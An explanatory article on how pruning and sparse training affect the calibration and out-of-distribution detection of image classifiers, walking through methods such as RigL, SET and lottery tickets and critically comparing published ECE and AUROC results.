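# Over-confidence in sparse neural networks: calibration and the detection of unknown inputs after pruning and sparse training

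## Sparse networks, calibration and the detection of unknown inputs

In a sparse neural network, most of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are zero. Zeros take little storage and need no multiplication, so engineers use sparse networks when memory, energy or time is limited. Several methods can remove 90% of an image classifier's weights with little loss of accuracy. Studies disagree on whether such a network's confidence still indicates when its answer is likely to be wrong.

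Calibration matters when people act on a network's confidence. A clinic might rely on a classifier for scans where its confidence is high and pass the rest to a doctor. This rule fails if high confidence no longer goes with high accuracy. For years, research on sparse training concentrated on accuracy and efficiency. *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2023) then examined the confidence of networks that stay sparse throughout training, and *Embracing Unknown Step by Step* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined how such networks respond to kinds of input absent from the training data.

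### Masks and the routes to a sparse network

θ is the list of all weights in a network. A mask m is a list of the same length, with a one for every active weight and a zero for every inactive weight. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written m ⊙ θ, keeps the active weights and sets the rest to zero. Sparsity is the share of zeros in the mask, so at 90% sparsity one weight in ten remains. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) instead uses the word for the share of weights that remain, so its 25% sparsity is 75% in most other papers.

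A single figure for the whole network can hide large differences between layers. If layer l has N^l weights and a share s^l of them is zero, the overall sparsity is

$$S = \frac{\sum_l s^l N^l}{N},$$

where N is the total number of weights. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, compared a uniform distribution of zeros with one that empties large layers more than small ones. Their test case was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. At 90% overall sparsity the uniform version reached 72.0% accuracy and the uneven version 73.0%, but the uneven version needed more than twice the computation per image.

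Pruning is the oldest way to make a network sparse. It starts by training a dense network, with all its weights active, then removes the weights that seem to matter least, usually those with the smallest absolute values. One-shot pruning removes them all at once. Repeated pruning removes a portion, retrains the network so the remaining weights can adjust, and then removes more. According to Evci and colleagues, removing 20% of the remaining weights per round takes ten rounds to reach about 90% sparsity. Gradual pruning spreads the removal over a single training run. These methods usually leave zeros scattered through the network. Structured pruning removes entire neurons or channels, which leaves a smaller dense network that ordinary hardware can run quickly.

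A lottery ticket also starts from a trained dense network, but keeps only the mask and discards the trained values. Frankle and Carbin give a network random initial weights θ₀, train it, prune the smallest weights to obtain a mask m, and reset the remaining weights to their values in θ₀. They then train the subnetwork m ⊙ θ₀ on its own. They hypothesize that a dense network contains a subnetwork that, trained this way, matches the full network's accuracy in no more training steps. For a small fully connected network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, repeated rounds of pruning and resetting produced tickets that kept the original accuracy with as few as 3.6% of the weights. The starting values matter as well as the mask. When Frankle and Carbin kept the masks but drew new random starting values, accuracy began to fall below the original with about 21% of the weights still in place.

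In deeper networks, the original starting values are often not good enough. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) generalises the procedure by rewinding the surviving weights to their values at an early training step instead of step zero. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) likewise reports that rewinding to an early epoch (one pass through the training data) gives more stable tickets. The search requires a lot of computation because every round is another training run.

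Sparse training keeps few weights active from the first step instead of pruning a dense network, and the mask usually changes during training. *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity* (Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), which begins with a random mask. After each epoch, SET removes a fixed fraction of the active weights closest to zero (30% of the active weights in the paper's experiments) and activates an equal number of others at random.

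RigL, the method of Evci and colleagues, replaces the random choice with one based on gradients. Consider a layer of 100,000 weights at 90% sparsity, with 10,000 active. In the default settings the mask changes every 100 training steps, and the share of active weights to replace falls along a cosine curve from 30% to zero. Halfway through this schedule the share is 15%, or 1,500 weights, and one update runs as follows:

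1. Rank the 10,000 active weights by absolute value and drop the smallest 1,500.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, with respect to the weights of the whole layer. For an inactive weight, the gradient measures how fast the loss would change if that weight moved away from zero.
3. Among the 91,500 positions now inactive, activate the 1,500 with the largest gradients in absolute value.
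4. Start the new weights at zero. Their activation then leaves the output of the network unchanged, though the large gradients should move them quickly.
5. Discard the gradients for inactive positions and resume ordinary training with 10,000 active weights.

Calculating gradients for a whole layer takes a lot of compute, but with one update every hundred steps, the average compute per step stays close to that of a sparse network. Evci and colleagues stopped changing the mask about three quarters of the way through training.

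Their ImageNet results give an idea of how much accuracy is lost with each method. The dense ResNet-50 reached 76.8%. At 90% sparsity, with zeros spread evenly over the layers, a fixed random mask gave 65.8%, SET 69.6% and RigL 72.0%. With five times as many training steps, RigL reached 75.7%. Networks with the same 90% sparsity can therefore be quite different, and a finding about one training method may not apply to another.

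### Confidence and calibration

A classifier with K classes produces K numbers for each input, the logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j)}.$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability is the confidence. For instance, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model predicts the first class with a confidence of about 0.84. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, modest changes in them can change the confidence a lot.

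Nothing in the formula guarantees that a confidence of 0.84 goes with being right 84% of the time. That agreement is calibration. In the notation of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, let Ŷ be the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. A network is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

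If a network is calibrated, about 80 out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 should be correct. This condition concerns only the predicted class. A stricter version requires the probabilities of all K classes to match the observed frequencies, but most experiments test the weaker condition.

A finite test set seldom contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins. For each bin B_m they compute the mean confidence, conf(B_m), and the share of correct predictions, acc(B_m). The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

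$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

with M bins and n predictions in total. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.95, and 85% of these are correct. The other forty have a mean confidence of 0.65, and 60% of these are correct. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08.$$

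Papers write this as either 0.08 or 8%. The network in the example is over-confident because its average confidence, 0.83, is higher than its accuracy, 0.75. If its average confidence were lower than its accuracy, it would be under-confident. One of several limits of ECE is that it doesn't distinguish between the two, because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference.

A reliability diagram shows whether a network is over-confident or under-confident. It plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one bar per bin. If calibration is perfect, the tops of the bars lie on the diagonal. Bars that fall short of the diagonal indicate over-confidence, and bars that rise above it indicate under-confidence. In the example, the bar at confidence 0.95 stops at 0.85 and the bar at 0.65 stops at 0.60, so the network is over-confident in both bins. The diagram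 does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap may concern only a handful of inputs.

The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_j/T)}.$$

With T = 2 the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence drops from 0.84 to about 0.63. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy cannot change. A T below one sharpens the probabilities instead. Guo and colleagues choose T on held-out data by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a loss that penalises low probability on the true class. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, dividing the logits by this single number cut the ECE of a 110-layer ResNet from 16.53% to 1.26%.

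### Unknown inputs

Calibration on ordinary test data does not measure how a classifier handles inputs that none of its labels fit. A classifier for ten kinds of object must still divide its probability among those ten when the photograph shows something else. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection assigns each input a score and rejects the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

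Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the confidence itself as the score, which they called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Their experiments show that this can work even when the confidence is badly calibrated, because detection depends on the order of the scores rather than their values. A digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but real digits tended to score higher still, and MSP separated digits from noise fairly well.

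The usual measure of that order is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. Suppose three known inputs score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80, and two unknown inputs score 0.90 and 0.60. The known input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scoring gives 50% on average, and perfect separation gives 100%. The classifier in the noise experiment reached 90%.

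A deployed system needs a particular threshold, and FPR-95 measures performance at one. The threshold is set so that the system accepts 95% of known inputs, and FPR-95 is the share of unknown inputs it also accepts, so lower is better. AUROC and FPR-95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested MSP with a network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and used crops from other photographs as unknown inputs. The AUROC was 95.3%, but the FPR-95 was 34.7%, which means that about a third of the unknown images were accepted.

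FPR-95 should be compared across papers with care, because they differ on which class is positive. Liang and colleagues count known inputs as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts unknown inputs as positive, so its FPR-95 is the share of known inputs rejected when the system catches 95% of unknown ones. AUROC is the same under either convention.

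How hard it is to detect unknown inputs depends on which ones the tester picks. Zhang and colleagues separate near-OOD data, which resemble the training images, from far-OOD data, such as house numbers or textures. For a dense ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, MSP gave an average AUROC of 88.03% on near-OOD sets and 90.73% on far-OOD sets. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the figures were 80.27% and 77.76%, so the far-OOD sets were no easier. Temperature scaling changed each of these four values by at most about one point. It can affect AUROC because dividing the logits by T preserves the order of classes within each input but can change the order of confidence between inputs.

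Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection to MSP in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They grant that it remains competitive with newer scores but argue that it measures uncertainty about which known label fits an input, not whether the input belongs to a known class. A classifier of cats and dogs may give low confidence for an ambiguous photograph of a cat, yet high confidence for an aeroplane that happens to share the features separating the two classes. Scores built on a network's internal features have a similar weakness. In a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the internal features for dogs largely overlapped those for cats, and a distance-based score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. Such failures occur in dense networks, so attributing a sparse network's poor detection to sparsity requires a comparison with a dense network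 under the same score and on the same data.

Papers use "OOD reliability" for three different properties. The first is the rejection of unknown classes, which AUROC and FPR-95 measure. The second is accuracy on corrupted inputs, for example, whether a classifier still labels a blurred photograph of a dog as a dog. The third is calibration on corrupted inputs, which a network can maintain as its accuracy falls if its confidence falls to match. ECE suits this third property because corrupted inputs still have a correct label. On unknown classes every prediction is wrong, so accuracy is zero and ECE reduces to the average confidence.

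Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial corruptions such as blur, fog and compression to the ImageNet test images at five levels of severity. As the corruption grew worse, several recent models became less accurate, but their expected calibration error (ECE) improved. These models had been under-confident on clean images, so the drop in accuracy brought it closer to their confidence. A paper that reports only accuracy or only ECE therefore doesn't show how the other changed.

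Researchers also disagree about which inputs a system should reject. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no accepted boundary between them. Some researchers hold that a classifier should handle every change that leaves the label intact, and that detectors should look only for new classes. Others would also reject severely corrupted inputs. Rejecting a blurred image can therefore count as correct on one benchmark and as an error on another.

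### Over-confidence in dense networks

The idea that modern networks are over-confident comes mainly from Guo and colleagues. In 2017 they compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration error grew with depth and width. It also grew with batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network, and when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was weaker.

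Guo and colleagues proposed a mechanism for over-confidence, though they did not claim to have shown its causes. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the confidence of those correct answers. This confidence carries over to test inputs, where more of the answers are wrong. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% during a phase in which the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by negative log-likelihood on the same test data.

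In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families. Two newer designs without convolutions, MLP-Mixer and Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were among the most accurate and best calibrated. Larger models within a family still tended to have somewhat higher calibration error, but neither model size nor the amount of pretraining accounted for the differences between families.

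Hekler and colleagues found that some later models were under-confident rather than over-confident. One of these was ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, which reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet with an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, but the correction did not always work when the data changed. For EVA, another recent model, a temperature fitted on clean images raised the ECE by 0.034 under the most severe corruption. The ranking of architectures changed again on medical images, where convolutional models were the best calibrated.

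Over-confidence is therefore well established for ResNets of the 2017 kind, but it does not occur in all dense networks. If sparsity raises confidence relative to accuracy, it makes calibration worse in an over-confident ResNet but could improve it in an under-confident ConvNeXt. Guo and colleagues linked over-confidence to higher capacity, which suggests that removing weights should reduce it. Yet Lei and colleagues, in their 2023 study of sparse training, report that a ResNet-50 became more over-confident.

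## Over-confidence in networks trained sparse from the start

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Lei and colleagues note that deep networks tend to be over-confident and report that "sparse training exacerbates this problem." They make this claim without specifying an architecture, dataset or level of sparsity, but the evidence in their introduction is narrower and comes from a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. In that network's reliability diagrams, the gap between confidence and accuracy is wider at 95% sparsity than in the dense version.

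### RigL on two networks

Lei and colleagues' main experiments use RigL at 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity. On the CIFAR datasets, they trained ResNet-50, which has more than 23 million weights, and Wide-ResNet-22-2, a 22-layer network with about one million, for 250 epochs each. On ImageNet, they trained ResNet-50 for 100 epochs, at only 80% and 90% sparsity. They ran every experiment three times.

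Most of these experiments compare RigL with CigL, the authors' own method, which adds a second, random mask during training. Few of them include dense networks. On ImageNet, for example, CigL had a lower ECE than RigL, but without a dense ResNet-50 for comparison, we cannot tell whether sparse training made calibration worse.

On CIFAR-10, plain RigL gave the following results, with the standard deviation of the ECE over three runs in brackets:

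| Sparsity | ResNet-50: ECE | ResNet-50: accuracy | Wide-ResNet-22-2: ECE | Wide-ResNet-22-2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0423 (0.001) | 94.02% | 0.0319 (0.003) | 93.12% |
| 90% | 0.0441 (0.001) | 93.84% | 0.0272 (0.001) | 92.26% |
| 95% | 0.0504 (0.001) | 93.19% | 0.0235 (0.001) | 91.02% |
| 99% | 0.0571 (0.001) | 91.31% | 0.0150 (0.002) | 83.82% |

The ResNet-50 results fit the abstract's general claim. ECE rises at every step in sparsity and is 35% higher at 99% sparsity than at 80%. The Wide-ResNet results do not fit the claim, because ECE falls at every step, to less than half its starting value. Both changes are many times larger than the standard deviations, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain either. Lei and colleagues discuss how calibration depends on sparsity only for the ResNet-50.

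The paper gives no ECE for a dense Wide-ResNet, so it is hard to tell how serious the exception is. Calibration could have worsened between 0% and 80% sparsity and then improved. At 99% sparsity, however, the general claim would hold only if the dense Wide-ResNet had an ECE below 0.015. For comparison, the dense ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.0381 on CIFAR-10.

If a network is over-confident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, the ResNet-50's mean confidence hardly changed between 80% sparsity (98.25%) and 95% sparsity (98.23%). Over the same range, accuracy fell by 0.83 percentage points and ECE rose by 0.81 points. At 99% sparsity, mean confidence was lower, at 97.02%, but accuracy had fallen further. The network became more over-confident because its accuracy fell faster than its confidence.

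By the same calculation, the Wide-ResNet's mean confidence fell from 96.31% at 80% sparsity to 85.32% at 99%. This drop of about 11 points was larger than the drop in accuracy, which was about 9 points.

### SET against a dense network

The clearest comparison with dense training is in the paper's appendix and uses SET instead of RigL. Lei and colleagues measured the ECE of a ResNet-50 at six levels of sparsity, starting with the dense network:

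| Sparsity | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (dense) | 0.0381 | 0.0841 |
| 50% | 0.0429 | 0.0931 |
| 80% | 0.0416 | 0.1058 |
| 90% | 0.0459 | 0.1290 |
| 95% | 0.0460 | 0.1282 |
| 99% | 0.0589 | 0.0873 |

(The original table labels both sets of values CIFAR-100, but its caption names both datasets, and the lower values evidently belong to CIFAR-10.)

All ten sparse networks had a higher ECE than their dense counterpart. On CIFAR-100 the increase was about 50% at 90% and 95% sparsity, but 4% at 99%. On CIFAR-10 it was between 9% and 13% at 50% and 80% sparsity, about 20% at 90% and 95%, and 55% at 99%. These figures are the best direct support for the claim. Since SET chooses new weights at random, the figures also show that the effect does not depend on using gradients to choose them, as RigL does.

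The appendix gives neither standard deviations nor accuracies for SET. Without standard deviations, little can be concluded from small differences in the table, such as the slightly lower ECE at 80% sparsity than at 50% on CIFAR-10. The missing accuracies are a bigger problem, because lost accuracy alone can raise ECE, as it apparently did with RigL on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-100, lost accuracy is less likely to explain the rise in ECE. Between 80% and 90% sparsity, SET's ECE rose by 2.3 percentage points, while RigL's accuracy with the same network and data fell only from 72.08% to 71.90%. Unless SET lost more than ten times as much accuracy as RigL, its mean confidence must have risen. So there may be two different effects, with confidence rising on the harder dataset and failing to fall on the easier one.

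Choosing a different dense architecture or training recipe can change calibration as much as removing nine tenths of the weights. The worst sparse ResNet-50 had an ECE of 12.9% on CIFAR-100, while the dense 110-layer ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested on the same dataset had an ECE of 16.53%.

### The rise, fall and rise of ECE

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Lei and colleagues also plotted ECE from 0% to 99.9% sparsity. ECE rises until about 95% sparsity, while accuracy stays close to that of the dense network. Beyond 95%, both accuracy and ECE drop, accuracy sharply. ECE rises again near 99.9%.

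The authors read the curve in the other direction, from the sparsest network to the dense one, and call it a double descent. They take the term from Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that a network's performance can improve, get worse and improve again as the network grows. Lei and colleagues treat the number of active weights as the size of the network and calibration as its performance. They then distinguish four phases:

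1. At 99.9% sparsity the network has too few weights to learn the data. Its accuracy is 23.5% and its calibration is poor.
2. With a few more weights it resembles a shallow network, which learns some patterns but lacks the flexibility to learn them all. At 99.7% sparsity accuracy is 41.7%. Calibration is good in this phase.
3. Around 95% sparsity it is a deep network that can represent complex patterns, but the sparsity constraint keeps training from exploring the possible weights properly. Accuracy is high and calibration is at its worst.
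4. The dense network has high accuracy and the moderate over-confidence that is usual for its kind.

The third phase matters most in practice. Engineers have good reason to choose a network at 95% sparsity, because it keeps nearly all of its accuracy with one-twentieth of the weights, but Lei and colleagues found the highest ECE at this sparsity.

The four phases are a reasonable description of one curve but a tentative explanation of it. The paper assigns networks to phases by accuracy and by analogy with shallow and deep models, and leaves more detailed, quantitative support to future work. It suggests measuring a network's effective depth to identify the phases. The curve also does not show whether networks are over-confident or under-confident, because ECE has no sign. The published reliability diagrams cover only the dense network and the one at 95% sparsity, so the high ECE at 99.9%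 sparsity could come from either.

Other measurements only partly fit the curve. With SET on CIFAR-100, ECE follows a similar shape, staying almost equal at 90% and 95% sparsity and falling steeply at 99%. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 shows no peak up to 99% sparsity with either RigL or SET. This could still be consistent with the four-phase reading, because CIFAR-10 is an easier task. RigL still reached 91.31% accuracy on it at 99% sparsity, so the network may not yet have entered the phase in which ECE falls.

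The same reasoning might account for the Wide-ResNet. It starts with so few weights that it could already be past the peak at 80% sparsity, and further pruning would then lower its ECE. However, the Wide-ResNet at 80% sparsity and the ResNet-50 at 99% both have a little over 200,000 active weights, yet their ECEs on CIFAR-10 were 0.0319 and 0.0571, respectively. Where a network lies on the curve must therefore depend on its architecture as well as the number of remaining weights.

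### A second set of SET measurements

In their 2024 paper on unknown inputs, Lei and colleagues measured SET again, this time with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained for 100 epochs instead of 250 and lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve instead of in steps. The means over three runs were:

| Measure | 80% sparsity | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
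| Accuracy | 94.03% | 93.94% | 92.56% | 87.58% |

Up to 95% sparsity, the pattern resembles the earlier one, but ECE rises only slightly. The increase of 0.004 from 80% to 95% is only twice the standard deviation of either value, which is weak evidence with three runs. The fall at 99% is larger, but accuracy has dropped by 5 points by then, so the lower ECE does not make the network a better choice.

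The result at 99% sparsity contradicts the earlier SET measurement on the same dataset, where the ResNet-50 had its highest ECE, 0.0589. The architecture, training length and learning-rate schedule all changed between the two studies, so there is no way to tell which of them reversed the direction. The same four people wrote both papers, so an outside replication would carry more weight than the second paper does. The second paper also gives no ECE for a dense ResNet-18 trained in the same way, so it is unclear whether the sparse network's ECE of 0.031 at 80% sparsity is already worse than the dense network's.

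### What a matched comparison requires

To isolate the effect of sparsity, a researcher would train dense and sparse networks with the same recipe and several random seeds, then compare them at matching accuracy. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026) comes close to this design. Kim trained three dense ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and paired each with a RigL network at 80% sparsity, training every network for 200 epochs. Average accuracy was nearly equal, at 94.66% for the dense networks and 94.50% for RigL.

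RigL networks would have been a good test of the claim about over-confidence, but Kim's published tables report changes in ECE for lottery tickets and not for RigL. The study confirms that a RigL network can match the accuracy of a dense one at 80% sparsity, but it doesn't establish how RigL affects calibration.

Accuracy is less well matched in the 2023 experiments. Lei and colleagues describe accuracy as comparable to dense training up to 95% sparsity, but RigL's accuracy fell by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 between 80% and 95% sparsity. These losses are small for most purposes, but not compared with the changes in ECE on CIFAR-10, because losing one point of accuracy at constant confidence adds 0.01 to the ECE of an over-confident network.

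The 2023 recipe also may not have achieved the best accuracy possible with RigL. At 80% sparsity, the ResNet-50 reached 72.08% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while Kim's lottery ticket, a ResNet-18 at the same sparsity with about half as many active weights, reached 73.75%. With CigL, the ResNet-50 reached 76.84%. A better-trained RigL network might therefore have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy, at least if its confidence stayed the same.

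Longer training can recover accuracy. Evci and colleagues gained almost four points on ImageNet by training with RigL for five times as many steps. The effect on calibration is harder to predict, because more steps could close the accuracy gap but could also make the network more confident, as Guo and colleagues proposed for dense networks. Lei and colleagues kept the number of epochs fixed within each study, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

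The number of seeds is a smaller concern. Three runs are few, but the main RigL trends are far larger than the variation between runs. More seeds would be most useful for the dense networks, because the appendix gives no standard deviation for them. Kim points out that ordinary retraining also changes some of a network's decisions, so attributing changed decisions to sparsity also requires an independently retrained dense network. The equivalent check for calibration would be whether the gap between sparse and dense networks exceeds the spread among dense ones. Testing more architectures would help more than adding seeds, because the two networks in the 2023 study moved in opposite directions.

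Another group, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), compared sparse training with dense training in *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?*, but only at 79% sparsity. According to Lei and colleagues' summary, sparse training did not improve calibration, which could mean that calibration stayed the same or got worse. In the same comparison, lottery tickets at the same sparsity were better calibrated than the dense network.

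## Calibration after pruning a trained network

Pruning starts from a dense network that has already learned its task, so the pruned network might be better calibrated than one produced by sparse training. Several studies report lower ECE after pruning, but others report higher ECE or a change that depends on the task. The studies differ in what they remove (single weights, filters, channels or whole layers), how much they remove, and whether they retrain the network afterwards.

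The results on image classifiers date from 2020 to 2024 and cover older designs such as VGG and ResNet, mostly on small images. Newer architectures can have quite different calibration, as Minderer et al. and Hekler et al. found for dense networks. The newest evidence, from June 2026, concerns language models.

### Pruned and fine-tuned image classifiers

The most favourable results come from Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*. They trained VGG and ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, pruned them by 10% to 70% in steps of ten points, and fine-tuned each pruned network for another 40 epochs at a low learning rate. They ran every experiment three times and compared three kinds of pruning:

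- Weight pruning ranks all convolutional weights in the network by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero.
- Filter pruning adds up the absolute values of the weights in each filter (the set of weights that produces one output channel) and removes the filters with the smallest sums.
- Channel pruning trains the original network with a penalty that pushes a scaling factor for each channel towards zero, then removes the channels with the smallest factors.

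After weight pruning, ECE was lower than in the original network at every ratio up to 70%, for both VGG-19 and a 110-layer ResNet. After filter pruning, ECE was lower than or similar to the original up to a ratio of 50%. Channel pruning gave the same result up to 40% for VGG-19 and 50% for a 164-layer ResNet. Beyond these ratios, ECE did not rise much above the original.

The percentages measure different things, however. In weight pruning, 50% means half of the convolutional weights. In filter pruning of the ResNet, it means half of the filters in the first layer of each residual block in the first of the network's three stages. With the usual dimensions of a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, removing those filters takes out about 2.4% of the network's 1.7 million weights. A stable ECE is unsurprising after such a small change, and the 50% limit is little evidence of how sparsity affects calibration.

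The size of the improvement from weight pruning is also hard to judge. Mitra and colleagues plot the ECE values without listing them, and they describe the effect as a substantial improvement in some places and as no impact in others. They mention fine-tuning only for the pruned networks. If the original was not fine-tuned, the pruned networks had 200 epochs of training and the original had 160. By Guo and colleagues' reasoning, further training should raise confidence and make calibration worse, so the extra epochs may have hidden part of the benefit of pruning. But at such a low learning rate, the extra epochs could instead have improved calibration. Fine-tuning the unpruned network for the same 40 epochs would separate the effect of pruning from that of extra training.

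Most measurements of RigL and SET start at 80% sparsity, which is beyond this benchmark's range. The ranges do overlap at 50%. At that sparsity, Lei and colleagues' ResNet-50 trained with SET had a higher ECE on CIFAR-10 than its dense counterpart, whereas weight pruning lowered ECE on the same dataset. The architectures differed, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

Mitra and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The pruned networks' ECE was again similar to or lower than the originals' at every level of severity. Corruption had a far larger effect than pruning. At the highest severity, accuracy fell from more than 90% to less than 55%, and ECE increased by more than 400%.

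### Opposite results at the same sparsity

In *Sparse Deep Learning*, Sun, Xiong and Liang (2021) pruned further, to sparsities between 80% and 95%. They use "pruning ratio" for the share of weights that remain, so a ratio of 10% is a sparsity of 90%. Mitra and colleagues describe the study as limited to sparsities of up to 20%, evidently because they read the ratio as the share removed.

Sun and colleagues' own method treats pruning as a problem of statistical inference:

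1. Train a dense network as usual.
2. Gradually add a prior to the training objective. A prior expresses which weight values are plausible before seeing the data. This one combines two bell curves centred on zero, one very narrow and one wide. It pulls weights that contribute little into the narrow curve, and leaves the others fairly free.
3. Set to zero every weight that more probably belongs to the narrow curve.
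4. Continue training the remaining weights.

A Bayesian version keeps drawing new networks instead of settling on one, and averages the last 75 of them. Sun and colleagues compared both versions with a dense network and with dynamic pruning with feedback (DPF), an existing method that prunes during training and allows removed weights to return. On CIFAR-10, the mean ECE over three runs was:

| Network and sparsity | Dense | DPF | Prior, one network | Prior, 75 networks averaged |
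|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, about 80% | 0.0263 | 0.0391 | 0.0233 | 0.0173 |
| ResNet-20, about 90% | 0.0263 | 0.0294 | 0.0175 | 0.0113 |
| ResNet-32, about 90% | 0.0261 | 0.0364 | 0.0192 | 0.0132 |
| ResNet-32, about 95% | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0149 | 0.0100 |

All the sparse networks were 0.4 to 2.8 percentage points less accurate than their dense counterparts. Those trained with the prior nonetheless had lower ECE, and Sun and colleagues conclude from this that sparsification is a useful way to improve calibration. The DPF column contradicts this as a general claim. With the same architecture and dataset and about the same sparsity, DPF gave a higher ECE than dense training in all four comparisons, although the difference at 95% sparsity is smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

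With DPF, lost accuracy explains only part of the increase in ECE for ResNet-20 at 80% sparsity, where ECE rose by 1.3 percentage points while accuracy fell by 0.8. For ResNet-32 at 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, enough to account for the whole increase in ECE. The accuracies for DPF come from an earlier paper, so they may belong to different runs from the ECE values.

The improvement with the prior may have little to do with sparsity. A prior that pulls weights towards zero resembles weight decay, and Guo and colleagues found that stronger weight decay improved calibration in dense networks. Averaging 75 networks can also lower confidence, because the confidence of an averaged prediction can never exceed the average confidence of the individual networks. A comparison with dense networks trained with the same prior, or averaged in the same way, would show how much of the improvement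 depends on sparsity.

The dense network also had a better negative log-likelihood, which depends on accuracy as well as calibration, than every sparse network of the same architecture.

### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket method keeps only the mask from pruning and retrains the remaining weights from their early values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assessed lottery tickets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?* (2022). Their procedure removes 20% of the remaining weights in each round, so the sparsity after n rounds is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 79% after seven rounds and 99.08% after 21.

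Chen and colleagues report that, at suitable sparsities within this range, tickets could match or beat dense networks on generalisation to changed data, uncertainty, interpretability and the shape of the loss surface. The suitable sparsity depends on the measure. Uncertainty and generalisation to certain changes in the data were more sensitive to sparsity than the other properties. The sparsest ticket with acceptable accuracy may therefore be worse calibrated than the dense network.

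A blog review of the study, also titled *Can You Win Everything with A Lottery Ticket?*, likewise reports that highly sparse networks that beat the dense one on calibration were harder to find than ones that beat it on generalisation. According to the review, networks with random masks and networks pruned before training were better calibrated than lottery tickets or networks pruned in one shot by weight size. The better-calibrated networks had mediocre generalisation, though, so good calibration may simply come with a weaker network.

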